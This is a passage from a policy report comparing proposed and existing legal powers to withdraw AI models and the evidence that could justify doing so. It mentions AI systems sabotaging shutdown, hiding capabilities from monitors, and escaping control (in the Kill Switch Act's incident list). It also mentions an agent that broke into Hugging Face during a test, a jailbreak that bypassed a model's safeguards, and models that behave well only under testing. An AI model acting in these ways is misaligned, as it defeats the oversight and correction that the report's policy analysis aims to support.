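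The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI, argues that the informal process is in some ways worse than formal licensing, because the FDA must give technical reasons tied to specific risks and companies can contest them. This fairly describes a contested withdrawal such as Makena's, but it makes the FDA's usual practice sound more formal than it is, since most withdrawals are voluntary.

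Some critics also suspect a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. That ruling concerned a different department and a different power, so it proves nothing about Lutnick's reasons. The government had also asked OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 in June, which suggests that its worry about cyberattacks extended beyond Anthropic. But without a written finding, the Commerce Department has little evidence to rebut the suspicion.

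Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary process. This gives developers a reason to cooperate with officials before a release. But the Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to enforcement, and recommends review thresholds that don't depend on what developers volunteer.

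## Who has legal power to withdraw an AI model, and on what standard?

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can make the developer of a general-purpose AI model withdraw or recall it. No American statute expressly gives anyone this power, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on export law instead. Several proposals in Congress would create such a power, but none had become law by the start of December 2026. They differ on whether harm must have happened first and whether an official or a judge should decide.

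### Article 93 and the steps before it

The AI Act gives the Commission several milder powers to use before withdrawal. An independent panel of scientists advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can send the office a formal alert (Article 90). The Commission can demand documents and information from the model's provider, usually its developer (Article 91). If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is obeying the law, or if the office needs to investigate a risk, the office can evaluate the model (Article 92). It can bring in outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

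Article 93 then allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The request is in effect an order, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may talk to the provider before the Commission makes a request. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department in June served the same purpose, although no statute was designed for them.

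The standard for withdrawal is vague. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly one that could spread widely because of what the model can do. The clause on withdrawal and recall contains no such condition. A European court would probably not accept weaker evidence for the harsher measure, since EU authorities must act proportionately, but the text does not settle this. European drug law is much more specific because it lists the only grounds on which authorities can suspend or revoke an authorisation.

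The AI Act defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. This definition and the Act's definition of recall cover only finished systems, yet Article 93 applies both words to the models inside them. This hardly matters for a hosted model, because the provider would shut it down whether the order was to withdraw or recall it. But it could matter a great deal if a provider argued that "withdraw" required it to refuse new customers but not to cut off existing ones.

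Providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have used Article 93 in the four months since. That is too short a time to tell whether it is reluctant to do so, especially since it would normally evaluate the model and negotiate first. The provider would also usually have at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. A withdrawal would apply only in the Union, so the model could stay on sale elsewhere, just as many drugs have been withdrawn in only one country.

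### What American law allows now

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 made pre-release testing voluntary in the United States, so it gives officials no authority to license a model or take one off the market. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the June restrictions as ad hoc and argues that without a clear statute, neither governments nor developers know how officials will handle advanced models.

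The frontier-model laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) do not appear to let an official order a model out of use either. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the laws and bills in these and other states focus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Developers must also report serious incidents, and can face audits or financial penalties depending on the state. A developer could obey such a law while selling a dangerous model, as long as it described the danger honestly and followed its own published rules.

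### The AI Kill Switch Act: an incident must come first

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to limit or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
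- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires anyone to have suffered harm. The fourth is so broad that it could cover many ordinary malfunctions, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files to free up space. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a small malfunction should not lead to a shutdown.

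The incident must already have happened, and it must have occurred outside "red-teaming" (controlled tests in which people try to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. The power is similar to grounding an aircraft after a crash. The Secretary could not have used it in response to the report that led to the June shutdown, because researchers had found the bypass and nobody is known to have used it to cause harm.

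The bill may not cover the case that prompted it. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, but the bill excludes structured testing and applies to companies that offer their systems to others. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. It could add that one of the models involved was already on the market, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. A court might accept these arguments, but the sponsors could easily clarify the text.

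The Kill Switch Act offers little protection against a mistaken order. It sets no standard of proof beyond the Secretary's determination. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order stays in force unless that court intervenes, and defying it could cost $20 million a day. The order has no expiry date, and the Secretary does not have to specify what would end it. The company must preserve the model's weights, so it could bring the model back if the order ended.

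### The FRONTIER Act: a forecast is enough

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", without waiting for an incident. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must come from the model giving help with a cyber weapon or a weapon of mass destruction beyond what is publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

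The closest match to the FRONTIER Act's power in American product law is the imminent-hazard power that the Health Secretary used against phenformin. Both let a cabinet member act on a prediction. But neither phenformin nor Vioxx would have met the bill's standard for withdrawal, because it counts only casualties from a single incident and these drugs killed patients one at a time. A model could therefore stay in use however many separate deaths or frauds it contributed to.

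Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before any technical assessment. The developer must first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent to allow this. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To extend the suspension, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives the facts and reasons, and can then issue a final order for 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The EPA's emergency suspension of a pesticide has a similar time limit.

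A developer can request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide the case within another thirty. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The government therefore bears the burden of proof, as it does in vehicle law but not in drug law. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but the burden may be light, because federal contracting rules use the phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief.

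The FRONTIER Act's wording on publicly available help could cause a dispute like the one over Fable 5, in which Anthropic argued in June that other models could find the same software flaws. A developer could say that help rival models already offer is publicly available, so its own model adds no catastrophic risk. But the bill separately excludes information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, which suggests that a rival model's answers would not excuse the developer. Congress would need to choose between the two readings, because only the first is based on a model's marginal risk.

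If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have restricted Fable 5's cybersecurity work without shutting out foreigners, because an order under the Act can apply to particular uses, users or safeguards. He would have had to state what Anthropic must do to end the restriction, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. The public might have learned little more than it did, because the Secretary has to publish only final orders, and the shutdown ended after 19 days, well within the provisional stage. Customers would have been worse off, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. That limit would probably have blocked the suit by Legion, the legal software company.

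The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer do so through a private letter under export law, but they could still try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

Another part of the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This test is closer to drug law, which also weighs benefits against risks, but the Secretary could not stop a model merely for failing it. An organization that found a failure would recommend corrections. It would refer the case to the Secretary, within 72 hours, only if the danger was imminent,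 so a model whose risks slightly outweighed its benefits could stay on sale for years.

### Anthropic's proposals: a judge decides

In an essay on 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments. Two days later, the government forced the company's newest models offline. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. These possible motives are a reason to read the proposal closely, and its details changed between June and October.

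In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) gave legislators several options for designing an agency's powers. The agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or not independent, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The first three grounds are meant to secure reliable evidence, as are many of the FDA's grounds for withdrawing a drug. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggested possible limits on this power, such as requiring the agency to sue or barring it from relying on its own view of the risk.

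NDTV's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Its Own AI Safety Bill To Lawmakers*, a Reuters report based on a Politico story, describes a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress by October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could do so.

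Anthropic's draft sets almost the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that a judge decides, which makes the draft the closest of the proposals to vehicle law, where judges also decide contested recalls. Those cases have taken years, though a federal judge can issue a temporary order within days in an emergency. A judge is less likely than a cabinet member to punish a company for political reasons, a fear some critics raised in June. But the government would have to persuade a judge who has no technical staff while the danger continued.

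Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the proposal lax and objects that developers could pay their own evaluators. The headline is misleading, because the draft requires a risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, not actual deaths. The objection about payment is stronger. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the pay could not depend on the results. But an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. In June, Anthropic had warned that companies might shop for lenient evaluators and suggested assigning highly rated ones at random.

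### The Senate draft, and the five powers compared

Senators were also negotiating a bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the bill, which would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. This power would resemble drug approval more than drug withdrawal, and might not cover models already in use.

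| | EU AI Act | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Necessary and appropriate" | An incident outside testing | Imminent catastrophic risk | Model judged unsafe | Imminent risk above a set level of harm |
| Who decides | European Commission | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | The government; details open | A federal judge |
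| Evidence | Usually an evaluation | The Secretary's determination | Preliminary view, then a written finding | Tests; the senators disagree about who should run them | Commerce's case in court, often after an evaluator's report |
| Appeal | EU courts | The Secretary, then an appeals court | Hearing, then courts after a final order | Federal court | Higher courts |
| Closest product standard | EU drug referral, with vaguer grounds | Grounding after a crash | Imminent hazard | Drug approval | Contested car recall |

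### Opponents and prospects

Trump opposes regulation of this kind. Truthout quotes him as writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By then his administration had already forced two models offline, so the government can act without such a statute, and without a published standard. The Cato Institute is more consistent because it objects to FDA-style approval and also criticises informal pressure on developers.

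Both House bills date from 23 July 2026, and each will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wanted to pass it before the session ended. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the other bill as referred to two committees in July, with no later action by September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte.

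They differ mainly on state law. The original bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will set the agenda from January, but Trump can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

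### How soon must a developer report an incident?

An official can use these powers only after learning of the danger, and the developer holds much of the relevant information. The proposals differ in how long a developer may wait before reporting an incident.

| Duty | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| US drug makers | 15 calendar days | The maker learns of a serious, unexpected side effect |
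| US carmakers | 5 working days | The maker determines that a safety defect exists |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident |
| Kill Switch Act | 15 days | The company becomes aware of the incident |
| Anthropic's June framework | 15 days | The developer has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
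| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |

The fifteen-day deadline for drug reports suits drugs better than AI. A report of one patient's side effect is usually a small piece of evidence that the FDA will combine with others. An AI incident may still be going on, and in fifteen days an agent that has escaped its developer's control could attack many more targets. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline is more realistic. Counting the deadline from when there is a reasonable belief also avoids the weakness in the carmakers' duty that GM's ignition switch exposed.

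The AI proposals would require developers to report much less than drug law requires of drug makers. A drug maker has to report a serious, unexpected side effect even if nobody knows whether the drug caused it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report stolen weights, a catastrophe, a loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. It would not have to report a jailbreak that got past a model's safeguards but had not yet led to any of these, so Anthropic would have had no duty under this provision to report the bypass that Amazon's researchers found. The private terms on which Fable 5 returned are stricter because they cover significant jailbreaks.

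## What would count as evidence that a deployed model is too dangerous?

The FRONTIER Act does not define the "adequate evidence" that would justify suspending a model. Officials could draw on incident reports, tests of the model's capabilities and safeguards, and controlled trials of people using it. Although any of these can raise serious doubts about a model, they cannot measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened. A decision to withdraw a model because of that risk will therefore always rest partly on judgment.

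### Incident reports and the rule of three

An incident report can prove that a model has contributed to harm at least once. Investigators with the developer's logs may also be able to trace how the harm happened, which doctors could not do for a heart attack in a patient taking Vioxx. Reports are a poor guide to how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. They are also hard to combine. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients only because the product and the experiences are similar enough to compare. Companies often train an AI model further or build other software around it, so two incidents with the same model may have involved different systems.

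A lack of incidents is even weaker evidence. If an event has not happened in *n* years of observation, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its yearly rate is below about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). This is because, at a yearly rate *r*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* years is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3.

Suppose that six frontier models have each been in use for three years without a catastrophe. That makes 18 model-years, so the yearly rate per model is probably below 3/18, or one in six. This rules out only a danger so large that hardly anyone would defend keeping the models in use. Even if each model had a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be an 83 per cent chance of seeing none in 18 model-years. It would take 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe to bring the limit down to one in 1,000. The rule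 also assumes that the danger stays constant, but developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

A clean record is much stronger evidence of safety for smaller harms that affect users one at a time, because each user is then a separate observation. If a million people have used a model and none has reported losing data through it, the rate of data loss is probably below three per million users, provided that users would have noticed and reported a loss.

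### Capability tests as surrogate endpoints

A capability test measures what a model can do, often by comparing it with human experts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Such questions test knowledge, so researchers have also developed longer exercises in which a model must use software to complete several steps of real biological work. Leading models match or outperform human experts on one of these exercises, *ABC-Bench* (2026).

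These scores work like surrogate endpoints in medicine, because researchers cannot wait to see whether someone carries out an attack. They are useful only if they predict what people can do with the model, and such predictions can fail, as one did for the drug Makena.

METR explains that developers could once help rule out a danger by showing that their model did worse than experts on tests. Models now beat experts on most biology tests, so developers can no longer use those tests this way. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a person using it may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer, or may lack the manual skill to follow a right one.

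The scores can also be inaccurate measures of the model itself. Carpenter and Ezell warn that test questions may have leaked into a model's training data, which would make it look more capable than it is. They also warn that training may teach an advanced model to behave well during tests but not in use. A high score is therefore best treated as a reason to demand more evidence, just as a drug's maker must prove the drug's safety again when there are "serious questions" about it.

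### Safeguard tests

A safeguard test checks whether people can get dangerous help from a model despite its protections. A successful jailbreak proves that there is a weakness, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none, because testers have limited time and methods. Carpenter and Ezell compare such testing to bank stress tests, which before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Anthropic's figure of more than 99 per cent for its repaired classifier has the same limitation, because it measures success against one known technique.

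An average refusal rate also doesn't show which harmful requests a model will answer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. About one harmful request in nine therefore gets through. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who reworded a request ten times would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting an answer, but some requests probably fail every time while others succeed easily. Anyone can also download Beam and try to train its refusals away, so the figures apply only to the model as Reflection released it.

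A reliable measurement of safeguards doesn't show how much harm they prevent. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), which tests safeguards for AI assistants in biology, states that claims about human capability or biological risk need separate evidence. A broken safeguard matters most when a capability test has already shown that the underlying model could be dangerous, as the US government believed about Fable 5.

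### A trial of novices in a laboratory

Controlled trials directly measure "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use AI and others to work without it, much as a drug trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. Early laboratory trials were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and another with ten.

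*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human help on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

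Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant. There were signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and the low end would mean that AI was a hindrance.

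The main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is better evidence against a very large effect.

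The result also casts doubt on capability tests as a surrogate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet when solving biological problems on a computer. Most of that advantage disappeared in the laboratory, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows how to handle cells better than text does.

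### Why a null result for 2025 models does not settle the question

The failures happened partly because the models gave bad advice, which later models may not do. For the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at how people chose which pieces of DNA to join, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method.

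That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did, about twice the rate the original count implied. Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. This doesn't prove that a new trial would find more uplift, because people given correct advice at this step might still fail at the next.

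Forecasters did not expect newer models to change the result much either. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong forecasting record. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. After learning that only 5.2 per cent had, respondents predicted 7 per cent for a repeat with 2026 models. Their first forecast was far too high, and they may have overcorrected.

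Trials are also slow. According to METR, setting this one up took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the faster capability tests still predict what people can do. The proposal covers only models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release, which excludes open-weight models. Trials can also test for other dangers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a 157-participant trial of AI help in cyberattacks that ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

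### When the decision depends on an assumed probability

A trial measures what novices can do, but a regulator still has to judge how likely a disaster is. Parry and colleagues asked respondents how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. A quarter of respondents said 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter 1 per cent or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range. Among those who answered again after the trial, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When respondents imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the median rose to 0.7 per cent.

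Disagreement on this scale can reverse a decision. Suppose a model is worth $2 billion a year more to its users than the next best alternative, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. As with Vioxx and Avandia, withdrawal is worthwhile if the expected harm exceeds the lost benefit.

| Assumed yearly chance that the model adds | Expected yearly loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $50 million | Keep |
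| 0.1% | $1 billion | Keep |
| 0.3% | $3 billion | Withdraw |
| 1% | $10 billion | Withdraw |

The decision changes at a probability of 0.2 per cent. Three of the probabilities in the table come from the forecasters' answers, but those covered outbreaks from every human cause, so the chance that any one model adds should be much smaller. The 18 model-years without an incident in the earlier illustration cannot show whether it is below 0.2 per cent, because they rule out only probabilities above about 17 per cent. The decision therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured, as did the forecast for the 737 MAX, which required knowing how many pilots would respond correctly.

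The benefit is uncertain too. The AI Now Institute argues that policymakers have concentrated on AI's risks and still lack clear evidence of its specific benefits. If the model were worth $20 billion a year, it would be withdrawn only if the chance of disaster were above 2 per cent, so it would stay in use at every probability in the table. The calculation is still useful because officials have to state how likely they think a disaster is, and others can then challenge the figure.

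### Marginal risk as a defence or a charge

The probability in the calculation is the chance of disaster that the model adds, called its marginal risk, because withdrawing the model could remove only that added chance. If an attacker could switch to an equally capable rival model, withdrawing one model would prevent very little. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in June when it said that other models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

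If a model is judged only by the danger it adds, every developer can argue against withdrawing its own. Suppose five companies offer models that can all help with the same attack. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would achieve nothing, so all five stay in use, even if withdrawing them together would make the attack much harder. This standard also allows the total danger to keep growing if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, because no single release adds much.

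Low marginal risk is a good defence against an order to withdraw a single model, because users would lose the product for almost no gain in safety. The defence fails if the order covers every model with the same ability, and the evidence for it helps to justify such an order. Drug regulators sometimes review a whole group together, as the FDA did in 2005 with Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra. If a developer makes this argument, an AI regulator could likewise test the rival models and, if the claim is true, extend the case to all of them.

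The developer should also have to show that the alternatives are available in practice. A rival model might find the same flaw in a laboratory with its safeguards off but refuse an ordinary customer's request. In that case, the model under investigation adds to the danger.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading jailbreaks that unblock help with cyberattacks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: none, low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It serves a similar purpose to the FDA's three recall classes, which give companies and officials a common way to describe how serious a problem is. A jailbreak's level depends on four criteria:

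- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix for the problem, but they may not lower it. This is a sensible protection against a developer that wants to explain away a bad result.

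The first criterion is more contentious because it measures marginal risk. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer scores zero, and the grading stops there. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is reasonable for flaws that defenders already know about. But existing tools include comparable AI models, so a jailbreak that works equally well on every leading model could also score zero, even if all of those models are dangerous.

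The scale would probably not have settled the dispute over Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the facts. The bypass would have received the lowest rating if Anthropic's account was accurate, but might have been rated critical if the administration's was.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, as it proposed the scale shortly after the June shutdown. It drew on feedback from partners and the government and has invited criticism, but developers who graded jailbreaks of their own models would have a reason to grade them low. An independent body such as CAISI could do the grading instead. The discoverability criterion needs particular care, because a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero on it, even though an attacker may have found the same technique.

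### Is AI too different from drugs?

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulation modelled on the FDA would suit frontier AI as it stands. Their objections mainly concern approval before sale, but they also apply to withdrawal, since both decisions depend on evidence about a product.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the product is ill-defined because companies can keep changing an AI model after its release. It is also unclear whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, should count as one product or two. But Carpenter and Ezell also note that drug law helped create the unit it regulates, which suggests a partial solution. A law on AI could likewise define a product as a particular version of a model together with its safeguards, and require a new assessment after a major change. This would work well for a hosted model but poorly for an open-weight one that thousands of people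 have modified.

Another objection is that the probabilities of AI's harms are unknown. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate statistically how often it will. Carpenter and Ezell fear that people may not even be able to list the disasters AI could cause. One reply is that emergency powers already allow decisions on rough estimates, as with phenformin, but officials knew that phenformin killed people and were uncertain only about how many. The AI Now Institute replies more convincingly that regulation produces knowledge. Drug companies were once secretive too, and the public learned more about their products because the FDA made them invest in research and documentation.

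Carpenter and Ezell also point out that AI's risks can spread. A drug's side effect harms the patient who took it, but an AI-assisted cyberattack can harm people who have never used the model, including people in other countries. Withdrawing a model in one country therefore protects its citizens less than withdrawing a drug would. This is a strong argument for international cooperation and for acting before many incidents have occurred, but a weaker one against regulation, because doing nothing would not stop the risk from spreading. Carpenter and Ezell add that countries don't always compete to have the laxest rules. Europe once had weaker drug standards than the United States and later moved towards the American ones.

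Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that the obstacles are permanent. In 1906 the American government gained the power to remove drugs from sale, decades before it began reviewing them in advance, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. A power to withdraw AI models would not need to wait for an approval system either. But they recognise that learning from experience this slowly is dangerous, since the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from.

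### What changes if the maker bears the burden of proof

When the evidence is this uncertain, whether a model is withdrawn can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a law required the withdrawal of any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the best estimate was that the 2025 models multiplied this chance by 1.4, but the plausible range extended to 2.6. On that evidence, the models would stay in use if the regulator had to prove a doubling, and would be withdrawn if the developers had to rule one out.

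Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence there is. A developer that loses its product when evidence is lacking has good reason to pay for a larger trial. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. If the regulator bears the burden, the developer may do better by not looking for harm, as GM did with its steering arms. But a developer that runs its own trials can choose a flattering comparison or leave out bad results, so someone independent would have to check the trials.

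No developer could prove that its model will not cause a disaster. Showing that the yearly chance is below 0.2 per cent, the point at which the decision changed in the illustration, would take 1,500 model-years without a disaster. A law that demanded this proof would remove every frontier model from use, including any safe ones. The law would have to require evidence that a developer can produce, such as how its safeguards perform in outside tests or how much the model helps novices in a trial of a set size. The regulator would also need to set the pass mark before the results arrived, which nobody had done for heart attacks and strokes when APPROVe began.

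## How could a model be restricted, phased out or brought back?

A developer that hosts a dangerous model can restrict it without shutting it down, by limiting who uses it, how much, for what purposes and with which tools. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the fullest early list of such steps, though only for hosted models. It was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation.

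### Steps short of a shutdown

Most of the steps resemble something that drug or vehicle regulators already do, but none of the matches is exact.

| Step | Closest measure | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ban some users, or admit only approved ones | Tysabri's registered clinics and patients | Attackers can open new accounts or steal approved ones |
| Cap the number of requests | A limit on a drug's dose | A single answer may be enough to cause harm |
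| Filter answers, or train an ability away | A software recall | People keep looking for ways round the repair |
| Forbid certain uses | A drug's approved uses; Waymo's freeway ban | A freeway is easy to recognise, but a user's purpose is not |
| Cut off tools such as web browsing | Allowing a drug only in hospitals | Users can do by hand what the model no longer does itself |
| Stop supply until an independent reviewer agrees | The grounding of the 737 MAX | Aviation has an established reviewer, and AI mostly does not |

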